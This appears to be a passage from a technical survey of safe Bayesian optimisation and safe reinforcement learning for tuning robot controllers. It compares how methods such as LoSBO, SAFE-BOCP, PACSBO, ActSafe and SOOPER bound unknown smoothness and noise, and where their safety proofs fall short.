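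A safe setting can still produce a negative clearance reading. If the true clearance is close to zero and the sensor reads 0.1 m too low, the robot appears to have hit the pillar, and someone may press the emergency stop. If E is doubled, the rule certifies a′ only if its true clearance is at least 0.1 m, so no reading there can be negative. Fiedler and colleagues used this doubled limit in their experiments.

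LoSBO's results in the table are better than those of Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct B. Its model could use a multiplier of 2, which is too small for a valid band on these functions but encourages bolder exploration. The absence of violations, however, follows from the theorem and the test setup. The researchers set L to 1.1 times the steepest slope of each true function, measured on a fine grid, and they knew the noise limit exactly. The experiment does not show what happens when an engineer guesses L too low.

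LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee of near-optimality. SafeOpt's proof relies on narrow bands to enlarge the safe set, whereas LoSBO certifies settings from individual readings. Suppose the true clearance is 0.30 m, the next grid setting could be 0.25 m worse, and the engineer has set E to 0.10 m although the noise never exceeds 0.04 m. LoSBO needs a reading of at least 0.35 m to certify the next setting, but no reading can exceed 0.34 m. SafeOpt could average repeated readings until its lower bound rose above 0.25 m. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some situations, though they saw none in their experiments.

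Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of settings. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids this by searching the safe set directly, which is easy because the set is a collection of balls around the tested settings. On functions of one parameter, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The researchers also tested it with two, six and ten parameters, but in those tests they compared it only with random search.

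Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to cars in *Lipschitz safe Bayesian optimization for automotive control*. Stenger and colleagues describe the task as tuning a lateral controller, which steers the car along its path. They cite the work as evidence that Bayesian optimisation can reduce the time and expertise needed to adapt such controllers to new vehicles.

### Whether L and E are easier to find

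Tokmak and colleagues object that LoSBO replaces one unknown, the norm, with two, the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit. They consider L about as difficult to estimate as the norm.

Fiedler and colleagues concede that engineers rarely know the exact Lipschitz constant L, and that a very cautious value slows the search just as a large B does. They also rule out the usual methods for estimating L from data, because these need measurements at settings that must already be safe. In their 2025 summary for control engineers, they suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave the engineer to judge each case. A simulation helps only if it doesn't underestimate how steeply the real constraint changes.

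Safe trials can refute either assumption but cannot confirm it. If L and E are both valid, two readings satisfy

|y_1 − y_2| ≤ L‖a_1 − a_2‖ + 2E.

With L = 2 m per unit and E = 0.1 m, readings at gains 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.4 m. A larger difference proves that L or E, or both, is too small. B can be tested in a similar way, since the data imply a smallest possible norm. But passing these tests does not rule out a narrow dip between the tested settings. If the robot clears the pillar by 1 m at two gains 0.01 apart, the clearance could still drop to −1 m halfway between them if the slope reached 400 m per unit. Only prior knowledge can exclude a slope that steep, and an engineer can judge a slope more easily than a norm.

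The noise limit is easier to investigate because the robot can repeat the safe seed as often as needed, but supporting a hard limit takes many repetitions. Without further assumptions about the noise, one would need about 5,800 runs with no error above E to conclude, with 95% confidence, that 100 later trials have at least a 95% chance of all staying at or below E. Even then, the noise may be greater at other settings.

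Normally distributed noise has no hard limit, so the guarantee would again be probabilistic. Setting E to the earlier margin of 0.66 m would keep the risk near 5% over 100 trials, but a reading of 0.6 m could not then certify any setting, no matter how many times the robot repeated it. A Gaussian process band with a multiplier of 7.10 needed six such readings to certify the tested setting. LoSBO therefore suits accurate sensors and repeatable machines better than noisy ones.

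### How sensitivity builds up over a run

Using either L or B means assuming that similar policies give similar results. Whether they do depends on how much a small difference grows or shrinks during a run.

Let x_t be the machine's state at step t, and let x_{t+1} = F(x_t, a) describe its motion under a policy with parameters a. Assume that one step multiplies any existing difference in state by at most λ, and that changing the parameters from a to a′ shifts the next state by at most c‖a − a′‖. If both runs start in the same state, the difference e_t between them satisfies

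e_{t+1} ≤ λe_t + c‖a − a′‖, with e_0 = 0.

Each step adds a new shift and multiplies all the earlier ones by up to λ. After H steps the difference is therefore at most

e_H ≤ c‖a − a′‖ (1 + λ + … + λ^(H−1)) = c‖a − a′‖ · (λ^H − 1)/(λ − 1).

For λ = 1 the sum is H. The robot's clearance cannot change by more than its position does, and this factor grows with H for every λ, so c times the factor is a valid Lipschitz constant for the clearance. The table assumes a run of 350 steps and c = 0.1 m per unit of gain. The last column shows how far LoSBO could extend the safe set from a setting with a guaranteed clearance of 0.5 m.

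| λ | Factor after 350 steps | L (m per unit) | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 350 | 35 | 0.014 |
| 1.05 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

The factor never exceeds 20, however long the run, if feedback shrinks disturbances by 5% per step. If disturbances instead grow by 5% per step, L becomes too large for any practical search to make progress. This is a worst-case bound, but a simple linear system with a constant input reaches it. A tiny change in a gain could still move a real robot's final position to the other side of the room, though not millions of metres away.

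SafeOpt has the same problem with B, because a steep function has a large norm. With the earlier prior standard deviation of 0.5 m and a length-scale of 0.5, B must be at least the steepest slope in metres per unit. If the function is as steep as the last row allows, B must be at least 5 × 10⁷.

Tokmak and colleagues expect this steepness mainly in unsafe regions. Their example is the system x_{k+1} = a·x_k, which converges to zero for a = 0.9999 and diverges exponentially for a = 1.0001. The horizon also affects how much the two cases differ. After 350 steps, they are at 97% and 104% of their starting distance from zero. After 100,000 steps, the first is at 0.005% of that distance and the second at about 22,000 times it.

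Shorter trials therefore make the return smoother. For λ = 1.05, cutting the trial from 350 steps to 50 reduces the factor from 5 × 10⁸ to 209. However, a short trial may end before a slow instability appears, so a setting that passes could still fail in normal use.

Steep changes in the constraint deep inside the unsafe region do not make the Lipschitz rule unsafe. An error occurs only if the rule certifies an unsafe setting from a safe one, so L only has to be large enough to cover the drop from each tested setting to the nearest unsafe one. For example, the engineer can record every clearance below −0.1 m as −0.1 m, which leaves the set of safe gains unchanged and may allow a smaller L. This does not help if the constraint falls steeply before it reaches zero.

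### Contacts and crashes

When the robot makes contact with objects, a small change in a setting can make the return jump. For example, the robot may have to cross a raised door sill on the way to its dock. If its gain is just above some threshold, it gets over the sill and earns a return of 10, but just below the threshold it gets stuck and earns 2. If the return must stay above 5, the constraint jumps from 5 to −3 at the threshold. No finite L is valid, and whatever value the engineer chooses, the algorithm will certify unsafe settings below the threshold after a safe trial close enough above it.

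The pillar is less of a problem. As long as the robot's motion changes continuously with its gains, its clearance shrinks continuously to zero before it touches anything, so any jump caused by the collision occurs at unsafe settings. But in walking and grasping, contact is often part of the task, so jumps can occur among settings the robot has to try. Stenger and colleagues list 28 of their hardware studies under locomotion and 17 under manipulation.

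Randomness can smooth out a jump in the mean return. If the gain needed to cross the sill varies uniformly between runs over a range of 0.4, the mean return rises steadily from 2 to 10 across this range, a slope of 20 per unit. The mean then has a Lipschitz constant, but a single return can differ from it by almost 8. LoSBO would need E = 8 and could never certify anything, because even a successful run gives a constraint reading of only 5. SafeOpt could average the readings, but it would have to allow for a noise level R of up to 4.

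A crash can also leave the algorithm without a measurement, because someone has to stop the run early. Stenger and colleagues describe a common heuristic of recording a fixed penalty for each crash. This creates its own jump unless the penalty matches the results just before failure, and they warn that designing a return that stays smooth at this border can take considerable expertise. Other methods train a classifier to predict which settings will crash, but it would have to learn from the failures that a safe search is meant to avoid.

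## Estimating the missing bounds from data (2023–2026)

SafeOpt computes its error bands from a norm bound B and a noise level R, but an engineer tuning a new machine usually knows neither. Researchers have tried to work around this by correcting the search after each violation, estimating B during the session, and bounding the noise from samples. A finite number of trials can't supply the missing information on its own, so each method either adds an assumption or weakens the guarantee.

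### Correcting the search after each violation

The algorithm SAFE-BOCP, from *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, assumes nothing about the shape of the constraint function. It needs a safe seed and a planned number of trials T, and it limits the share of unsafe trials:

(number of unsafe trials) / T ≤ α,

where the user picks α above zero. If the constraint measurements contain no noise, the limit holds with certainty.

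The method borrows from online conformal prediction, a technique that widens or narrows a model's error bands according to how often they have been wrong so far. SAFE-BOCP keeps a running score Δ_n, which it updates after each trial:

Δ_{n+1} = Δ_n + η(err_n − α_0).

Here err_n is 1 if trial n was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and α_0 is an internal target slightly below α. The score determines the confidence multiplier for the next trial,

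β_n^(1/2) = Φ⁻¹((1 + Δ_n)/2),

after the algorithm has replaced negative scores by 0 and scores above 1 by 1. At a score of 0 the multiplier is 0, so the robot may try any setting with a non-negative predicted clearance. At a score of 1 the multiplier is infinite, and only the safe seed remains.

With T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, α_0 is 0.276. If the first trial hits the pillar, the score rises to 1.45 and the robot has to return to the seed for the second trial. Each safe trial then lowers the score by 0.55. If the later trials are safe, the multiplier is 1.64 for the third trial, 0.45 for the fourth and 0 again for the fifth.

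The proof uses only this arithmetic. A violation can occur only while the score is below 1, and it raises the score by η(1 − α_0), so the score never reaches 1 + η(1 − α_0). The score also equals its starting value plus ηT times the difference between the violation rate and α_0. A limit on the score is therefore a limit on the rate, and the algorithm chooses

α_0 = (Tα − 1 − 1/η + Δ_1/η) / (T − 1)

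so that this limit is exactly α. The Gaussian process plays no part in the argument. The guarantee would hold even if its predictions were worthless, although the search would then spend much of its time at the seed.

For the same reason, the method can't rule out violations altogether. A collision affects the score only after it has happened, and without any assumption about g, only the seed is certain to be safe. The theorem is stated for every α above zero, but the proof needs α_0 to be at least zero. With the values above, α must therefore be at least 3%. A single collision in a session of 50 trials is a rate of 2%, so without further assumptions, no algorithm that moves beyond the seed could guarantee a rate of 1%.

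The limit also applies to the whole session, not to each part of it. After 20 safe trials in this example, the score is −11, so the robot could then hit the pillar nine times in a row before the algorithm sent it back to the seed. Such a limit may be acceptable for a padded pillar, but it is useless for a glass case because the first collision does the damage.

### When the violations are hard to see

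With noisy measurements, a positive clearance reading can come from an unsafe trial. The noisy version of SAFE-BOCP therefore counts a trial as unsafe whenever the reading is below a threshold ω, chosen so that

P[noise ≥ ω] ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T).

If the noise is independent between trials, with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm detects every true violation, and the violation rate stays within α. This guarantee relies on an assumption about the upper tail of the noise instead of one about the constraint function.

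This caution can stop the search. For T = 25 and δ = 0.1, each trial may have at most a 0.42% chance of missing a violation. If the clearance readings have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the threshold is 0.53 m, and a seed with a true clearance of 0.6 m gives a false alarm in about 36% of trials. With α = 0.1, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, the internal target α_0 is 4%, so the score tends to rise even while the robot stays at the seed. The printed proof doesn't account for these false alarms, but the guarantee still holds because they only make the algorithm more cautious.

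The user can also estimate the tail probability from recorded noise. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, the estimate plus a margin ψ is a valid upper bound with probability at least 1 − exp(−2mψ²), where m is the number of noise samples. The margin must be below 0.42% here, so 95% confidence requires about 85,000 samples. A user who can run only a few dozen trials on a robot needs information about the noise from another source.

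The main experiment compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on functions of one parameter, in 1,000 runs of 50 trials with noiseless constraint measurements. Both algorithms used a length-scale three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the session, although its target was zero. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its limit of 30% throughout and reached 97.5% of the best return by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5%.

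With the right length-scale and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 trials and reached about 83% of the best return. SAFE-BOCP with a 10% violation limit reached 84.5%, so allowing violations improved the return very little when SafeOpt's assumptions were true.

The algorithms also recommended 100 films to each of ten users, with a rating below 4 counting as unsafe. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, recommended films rated below 4. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of such films within each limit the researchers tried. The method suits this task because a disappointing film does little harm and the user's rating identifies it immediately.

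### Why trials give only a lower limit on the norm

The other approach keeps SafeOpt's certification of each setting before the trial and tries to estimate B. Suppose the readings are exact, and let s be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all of them. Any other function g with the same readings differs from s by a function that is zero at every tried setting, and

‖g‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g − s‖².

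The trials determine only the first term, so the norm is at least ‖s‖ but could be any amount larger. An estimate based on ‖s‖ can therefore be too low, and Tokmak and colleagues cite several earlier works that observed this. They also describe a 2019 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that shortens the length-scale and raises the norm bound as the session goes on. The true function eventually meets the assumptions, but nobody can tell when, and the method has no safety guarantee.

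Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, fill in the unknown part with random functions. Each one is a weighted sum of kernels,

ρ(a) = Σ c_s k(a, x_s), with the sum running over s = 1, …, M.

The first n centres x_s are the settings already tried, and their weights c_s make ρ match the readings up to noise. The remaining centres are random points in the parameter range, with random weights between −c̄ and c̄. Each function's norm is easy to calculate because ‖ρ‖² is the sum of c_s c_t k(x_s, x_t) over all pairs of centres.

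The algorithm generates J such functions and requires

B ≥ (average of their norms) + (range of possible norms) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2J)).

The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. A small neural network produces an initial estimate of B, and the algorithm increases the estimate if it fails this test.

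When the true function had a norm of 1, the required bound calculated from 5,000 random functions was 5.71 after five trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The bound falls because the random parts must equal zero at more settings as the number of trials grows, and this would happen whatever the true function did between those settings.

The theorem states that B is at least the true norm with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. The probability refers only to the computer's draws. More draws make the average more accurate but give the engineer no new information about the robot. If the true norm is larger than the expected norm, B can be too small however many functions the computer generates.

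Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that break the assumption, especially ones with a large norm when there are few trials and c̄ is small. One of their own tests probably used such a function. Its true norm was 2, and they set c̄ to 0.04 with 100 centres, which gives a typical random function a norm of about 0.23 before any data. SafeOpt with a norm bound of 0.4 made unsafe trials on this function while PACSBO did not, but PACSBO's safety here was probably due more to the neural network's guess than to the theorem.

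They also tuned two gains of a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that has to balance a rod upright. None of the 15 trials failed. They left a proof of the whole algorithm's safety to later work.

### The true function as one more draw

Tokmak and colleagues gave that proof in 2025. They generate the random functions in the same way as before, but now assume that, given the data so far, the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The true function, which describes the robot, is then like one more random function.

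Under this assumption there is no need for an average. The algorithm sorts the m random norms, discards the r largest and takes the largest one left as B. The user chooses p, the acceptable risk that the true norm exceeds B, and κ, the acceptable risk that the m draws were unrepresentative. The number r is then the largest that satisfies

Σ_{i=0}^{r} C(m, i) p^i (1 − p)^(m−i) ≤ κ,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of m. This is a version of the scenario approach, which replaces an unknown quantity with a finite number of samples and calculates how well they represent it.

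The experiments used m = 1,000, p = 0.1 and κ = 0.01. These values give r = 78, so B is the 922nd smallest norm. With p = 0.01, the algorithm could discard only the two largest norms. A second neural network can raise B as a precaution, but the theorem does not depend on that network.

The safety theorem combines this norm estimate with SafeOpt's usual proof. With confidence at least 1 − κ over the random functions, every trial in the session is safe with probability at least (1 − p)(1 − δ). This is 89.1% for the experimental values, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The theorem would therefore allow an unsafe trial in roughly one session in nine, and nearly all of this risk comes from the norm estimate.

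The proof seems to have a gap when it goes from one trial to the whole session. It lets B fall from trial to trial by always keeping the smallest estimate so far. Each estimate has a risk of at most p of being too small, but the smallest of 30 estimates can be too small more often than any single one. One could close the gap by dividing both risks among the planned trials. For 30 trials, about 2,400 random functions per trial are enough if the algorithm discards none. This takes only modest computation, but B would be larger and the search slower.

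The guarantee also no longer holds for a fixed function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is in effect a prior on the true function, which puts the method in the Bayesian setting. They choose up to 500 centres and weights between −1 and 1, and point out that this allows norms of up to 500. Before any data are observed, however, a typical norm is only about √(500/3), or 13, because the random weights mostly cancel, and a norm of 50 practically never occurs.

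To test the estimate, the researchers generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. The algorithm underestimated the norm in two cases, or 1%, where the theorem allows about 10%. But these test functions were generated in nearly the same way as the random functions, and their norms were below the random functions' typical norm of 13. The result confirms that the calculation works when the assumption roughly holds. It doesn't show whether a real machine's constraint function resembles the random functions.

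### A separate norm for each neighbourhood

A constraint function may be steepest deep in unsafe regions, so one norm for the whole parameter range can be needlessly large. Both algorithms therefore also estimate norms on smaller regions, since restricting a function to a smaller region never increases its norm and usually reduces it.

PACSBO uses three regions: the convex hull of the tried settings, a slightly larger region around it, and the full range. The 2025 algorithm places cubes of several sizes around every tried setting. For each cube, it computes a norm, a safe set and a candidate trial, then it runs the most uncertain candidate across all cubes. Each cube has its own grid, which can stay fine near the tried settings even when a policy has eight parameters.

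The safety theorem applies to each cube if its assumption holds there. With three cubes around each setting, 30 trials produce 91 regions, including the full range. An underestimated norm in any region that supplies a trial could lead to a violation, and the proof does not add up these risks across regions.

The local version improved the return without a safety violation in all six simulated tasks that Tokmak and colleagues used to show the effects of a wrong norm bound. In the two largest tasks, a running robot with six parameters and a four-legged robot with eight, SafeOpt barely explored even with a small norm bound because its grid was too coarse. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of estimating the norm with the effect of using finer local grids, which would also help a method with a guessed norm.

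All 30 trials were safe in a hardware test that tuned two gains on the Furuta pendulum, but a single session is weak evidence about the failure rate.

### Bounding the noise from samples

The error band also depends on the noise, which the usual proof requires to be sub-Gaussian with a known constant R. Radar and lidar readings can have heavier tails, and their spread may change with the parameters. In their work on noise models, Tokmak and colleagues replace the sub-Gaussian assumption with the assumption that a computer can draw samples from the true noise distribution. They still assume that the norm of every function is known.

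Before trial n, the algorithm draws m noise samples for the return and each of the q constraints, and takes the largest absolute value for each function as its noise bound ε̄_n. The number of samples must satisfy

Σ_{s=0}^{q} C(m, s) p^s (1 − p)^(m−s) ≤ 6κ/(π²n²).

With confidence at least 1 − κ over the samples, every trial n then has a risk of at most p that its noise exceeds any of these bounds. The factor n² keeps the sum of the κ terms finite, as in the 2009 proofs. For p = 0.1, κ = 0.001 and one constraint, the algorithm needs 94 samples before the first trial and 201 before the 200th, which takes a computer almost no time.

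The bounds enter the confidence multiplier as

β_n^(1/2) = ‖h‖ + √(c_n/λ) · √(ε̄_1² + … + ε̄_n²),

where λ is the noise variance used in the model and c_n is a number below 1 that depends on the tried settings. The formula works for any noise distribution, but it has to allow for errors that all push the estimate in the same direction. After n trials at one setting, the model's standard deviation is about √(λ/n), while the sum under the root has grown in proportion to n. The two effects cancel, so the noise part of the band stays at about ε̄ no matter how often the robot repeats the setting. The sub-Gaussian band keeps shrinking in this case because its proof lets positive and negative errors average out.

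The theorem guarantees both safety in every trial and a near-optimal policy, jointly, with probability at least 1 − p and confidence at least 1 − κ. Again, the argument does not fully support the claim about the whole session, because the sample-size condition limits to p the risk that the noise exceeds its bound in a single trial, not across all trials. In a session of 200 trials with these sample sizes, about one noise value per function is expected to exceed its bound. The band may still hold, because it depends only on the sum of squares, which for normal noise is well below its limit. Replacing p with p/200 would give a strict joint guarantee over 200 trials, but it would raise the number of samples before the last trial to about 42,000.

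### The simulated Franka arm

The largest experiment tuned a controller for a simulated Franka robot arm that had to reach a target position. Two parameters set how heavily the controller penalises tracking errors and control effort, and an optimal-control calculation turns them into gains. The return rewarded reaching the target quickly with small inputs, and the constraint required the distance to the target to decrease sufficiently. The best returns occurred where the constraint was nearly violated, which made the task harder. In 200 trials from a single safe setting, the algorithm found a better controller without violating the constraint.

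In the experiment, Tokmak and colleagues assumed normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, rather than heavy-tailed noise, and set the norm of both functions to 1. The noise bound in each trial was then close to 0.03, and the multiplier rose from about 1.3 to about 5 over the session. The proof of near-optimality can't reach their target accuracy of 0.001, because the noise part of each new band stays near 0.03. They state that they have no general conditions under which the search finishes in finite time.

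They tested heavy-tailed noise on a synthetic function of one parameter, a. The noise came from a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, multiplied by |a|/5, so its spread grew with |a|. Their algorithm stayed safe, while one with the usual sub-Gaussian band did not. But they set the second algorithm's noise level, R, to 0.00001, when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22 at a = 1. Setting R too low by a factor of 20,000 would probably have caused violations with Gaussian noise as well.

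The sampling assumption is easy to meet in a simulation, where the programmer chose the noise. On a real robot, the engineer has to estimate the noise distribution from repeated runs, and a small number of runs tends to miss rare large errors. If the true noise has a heavier tail than the samples, the stated probabilities no longer apply.

### A dip between two trials

How much would the norm have to increase for an unsafe setting to go unnoticed between two safe ones? With exact readings, a function that takes the value v at an untried setting a satisfies

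‖g‖² ≥ ‖s‖² + (s(a) − v)²/σ_n²(a),

and some function attains this minimum. Since σ_n(a) is positive at an untried setting unless the other readings fix the value there, a dip of any depth is compatible with the data at some finite norm.

The table assumes a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, a length-scale of 0.1 and unit variance, as in most of these experiments. The robot measures a constraint value of exactly 1 at two settings. In the last column, the constraint falls to −0.1 halfway between them.

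| Distance between the trials | Smallest norm that fits the readings | Smallest norm with the dip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 3.0 |
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 8.5 |
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 21 |

Spacing the trials more closely increases the norm a function needs to contain the dip, but does not rule the dip out. SafeOpt excludes the dip in the last row if the engineer assumes any B below 21. The algorithm with sampled noise also takes the norm as given, so its samples provide no evidence about the dip.

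PACSBO and its successor rule out the dip if functions like it are rare enough among the random ones. In the earlier example, PACSBO's required bound had fallen to 1.71 after 50 trials. With that bound and exact readings, the band halfway between two trials 0.02 apart extends about 0.09 below the mean, so the algorithm would classify that setting as safe. If the dip is real, the robot hits the pillar there, and the 50 safe trials before it will have narrowed the band without revealing the dip.

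SAFE-BOCP may send the robot into the dip, record the violation and choose later trials more cautiously. Its guarantee allows such trials, so it still holds as long as the robot survives them and the sensors detect the violations.

More trials on the same machine cannot show which assumption is right, but data from similar machines might help. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* cites a method by Rothfuss and colleagues that learns the constraint model from earlier tuning problems, but has no formal safety guarantee. An engineer could also plot some of the random functions before the first trial and compare them with what is known about the machine. If the real constraint could drop more sharply than any of the plotted functions, c̄ or the number of centres is too small, or the length-scale is too long.

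## Guarantees for full reinforcement learning (2024–2026)

A drone that flies for five seconds and reads its sensors 60 times a second records 300 observations of how it responds to commands. SafeOpt and most of its successors reduce these to one return and one value per constraint. Full reinforcement learning can instead learn from every step by modelling the dynamics, the rule that turns the machine's current state and action into its next state. Data from one policy then help to predict how others will behave, because the drone's dynamics don't depend on its controller. The policy can also be a large neural network, since the model's inputs are states and actions instead of network weights.

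Let x_t be the state and u_t the action at step t of a run with H steps, so that

x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t) + w_t,

where F is unknown and w_t is random noise. Each step brings a reward and a cost between 0 and C_max. Writing J_r(π) and J_c(π) for the expected totals over a run with policy π, the task is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_max.

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Setting g = J_max − J_c(π) gives it the earlier form. For example, if each step in which the robot touches the pillar has a cost of 1, J_max limits the average number of such steps per run.

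The smoothness assumption now applies to F. A separate Gaussian process models each state variable. If each component of F has norm at most B, Chowdhury and Gopalan's band contains F at all states, actions and trials with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer still has to supply B. Using a simulator as the prior mean can make this easier, because B then only has to cover the difference between the simulator and the machine. Contact remains a problem because the next state can jump, for example when a wheel meets a door sill, and no finite B is then valid with a continuous kernel.

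### From an error in the next state to an error in the cost

An error band on F is useful only if it limits the error in J_c. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves such a limit. For any other dynamics function F̃ inside the band, the difference between the costs predicted by F̃ and F is a sum over the steps of a run. Each term compares the cost of the rest of the run under F̃ when it starts from the next state produced by F and when it starts from the one produced by F̃.

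The noise keeps each term small. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the two predicted states are a distance Δ apart, the distributions of the next state overlap heavily when Δ is much smaller than σ. The remaining cost is at most H·C_max, so its expected value differs by at most H·C_max·Δ/σ. For predictions 1 cm apart and noise of 10 cm, this is a tenth of the largest possible cost. Inserting the band for Δ and adding up the steps gives

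|J_c(π, F̃) − J_c(π, F)| ≤ H·C_max · (1 + √d_x) · (β_n^(1/2)/σ) · E[ Σ ‖σ_n(x_t, u_t)‖ ],

where d_x is the number of state variables and the expectation is over real runs of π. The same argument works for the return.

The errors add up over the run instead of multiplying, so the bound avoids the exponential growth with the horizon found earlier for Lipschitz constants. This depends on the noise being Gaussian. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a proof for general sub-Gaussian noise would need further Lipschitz assumptions and would bring back the exponential growth.

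The bound is still very loose. For a run of 50 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and a multiplier of 3.5, knowing J_c to within 1 requires the model's uncertainty at each step to average less than 0.000004, about 1/26,000 of the noise. If the state-action pair at each step had to be measured separately, that would take about 2.8 billion measurements of each pair.

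### ActSafe: learning the dynamics before the task

ActSafe, the algorithm in *ACTSAFE*, starts from a set of policies known to be safe. It keeps every dynamics function that fits inside all the bands so far and computes each policy's worst-case cost J̄_n(π), the highest cost under any of these functions. A new policy π joins the safe set if some π′ already in the set satisfies

J̄_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ J_max.

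This is the Lipschitz rule of SafeOpt with a different distance. Apart from upper caps on each term, D is

D(π, π′) = E[ Σ ( L_c + H·C_max·L_F/σ ) · ‖π(x_t) − π′(x_t)‖ ],

where L_c and L_F are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics and the average is over runs of π′. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units are at distance zero, because they take the same actions. The proof uses L_c only for changes in the action, so a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot touches the pillar causes no difficulty.

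In the first stage, ActSafe ignores the reward and picks the safe policy that it predicts will visit the states and actions where its model is most uncertain. It makes this prediction using the plausible dynamics that would lead to the most uncertainty, but judges a policy's safety by the worst case. In the second stage, it optimises the return within the enlarged safe set.

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a safe seed, continuous policies, Lipschitz dynamics and costs, and a norm bound on F. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial then satisfies the cost limit in expectation. The safety proof is: J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ J̄_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ J_max.

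For near-optimality, As and colleagues reuse the reachable-set proof, with the model's cost predictions in place of the bands on g. A set of continuous policies is infinite, so the proof can't count settings as SafeOpt's did. It fixes a number m of expansion steps and compares the result with the best policy reachable in m steps. ActSafe comes within ε of that policy's return after n* trials, where n* is the smallest number with

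n*/(β_{n*}² γ_{n*}) ≥ (m + 1) H⁶ C⁴ d_x σ_0² / ( ε² ln(1 + σ_0²/σ²) ).

Here σ_0 is the prior standard deviation and C = (1 + √d_x)·max(C_max, R_max, σ_0)/σ, where R_max is the largest reward per step. The printed theorem omits the division by σ, but the proof includes it.

With the values of the previous example, ε = 1, an information gain of 10, ten expansion steps and both R_max and σ_0 equal to 1, the bound is about 2 × 10²⁰ trials. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the bound by 64. Halving the noise makes it about twelve times larger, because the proof relies on noise to blur small errors. Ten expansion steps also reach only policies close to the seed. If L_F = 1, L_c = 0 and the seed's worst-case cost is 1 below the limit, a policy certified in one step can differ from the seed by at most 0.00004 per action on average.

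As and colleagues describe the theoretical algorithm as difficult to implement. Their practical version drops the distance D and accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is below the limit. If the worst case could be computed exactly, safety would still follow directly from the band, as it did when Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant. That computation is also intractable, so As and colleagues approximate it in their experiments.

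With Gaussian process models, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten trials each without incurring any cost. A version that relied on the model's mean prediction violated the constraints, as did OPAX, an exploration method without constraints. ActSafe ended with a lower return than both.

The larger tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with camera images as input and policies with 750,000 parameters. An ensemble of neural networks replaced the Gaussian processes. Because As and colleagues considered safety impractical for a network with random initial weights, they first allowed 200,000 steps of unconstrained data collection (200 runs of 1,000 steps). Afterwards, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the competing methods and a slightly lower return than the best of them. ActSafe computes its pessimism by multiplying the disagreement within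 the ensemble by a hand-tuned factor, and the theorem does not cover this method.

### SOOPER: falling back on a safe policy

During ActSafe's first stage, the machine may perform its task arbitrarily badly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SOOPER to learn the task and the dynamics together. SOOPER needs a conservative prior policy π̂ that meets the cost limit under every dynamics function considered plausible at the start. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data, for example.

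The learned policy π_n controls the machine until continuing might use up the cost budget. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate Q of the cost still to come, assuming that the machine takes this action and then follows the prior policy:

cost so far + Q(x_t, u_t) < J_max.

If the test fails, SOOPER switches to the prior policy. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and Q is 5. The total of 9 passes the test. If the next proposed action gives a total of 11, SOOPER switches, and the earlier test showed that the expected total will then be at most 9. The safety proof applies this argument by induction. It assumes that the switch lasts for the rest of the run, although the printed rule would allow the learned policy to return.

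Wendl and colleagues compute Q without searching for the worst dynamics by predicting the cost with the model's mean and adding λ‖σ_n(x_t, u_t)‖ at every step. The theorem requires a large λ, about 10,400 if costs are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step and the other values are those used above. A model uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add 1,040 to the predicted cost, although no run can cost more than 100. Until its model became much more accurate, a robot using this λ would hand control to the prior policy immediately.

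SOOPER trains π_n in the learned model. Whenever the safety test would fail, the simulated run ends and receives as its final reward a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would collect from there. The learner therefore benefits from avoiding the fallback only where it can do better than the prior policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration and enlarges the range of safe behaviour. Because the simulation includes the safety rule, ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the planning problem without separate constraints.

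Wendl and colleagues assume normal noise, known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and a known norm bound. Besides safety in every trial, their second theorem bounds the cumulative regret after N trials:

R_N ≤ O( γ_{N ln N}^(7/2) · √N ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

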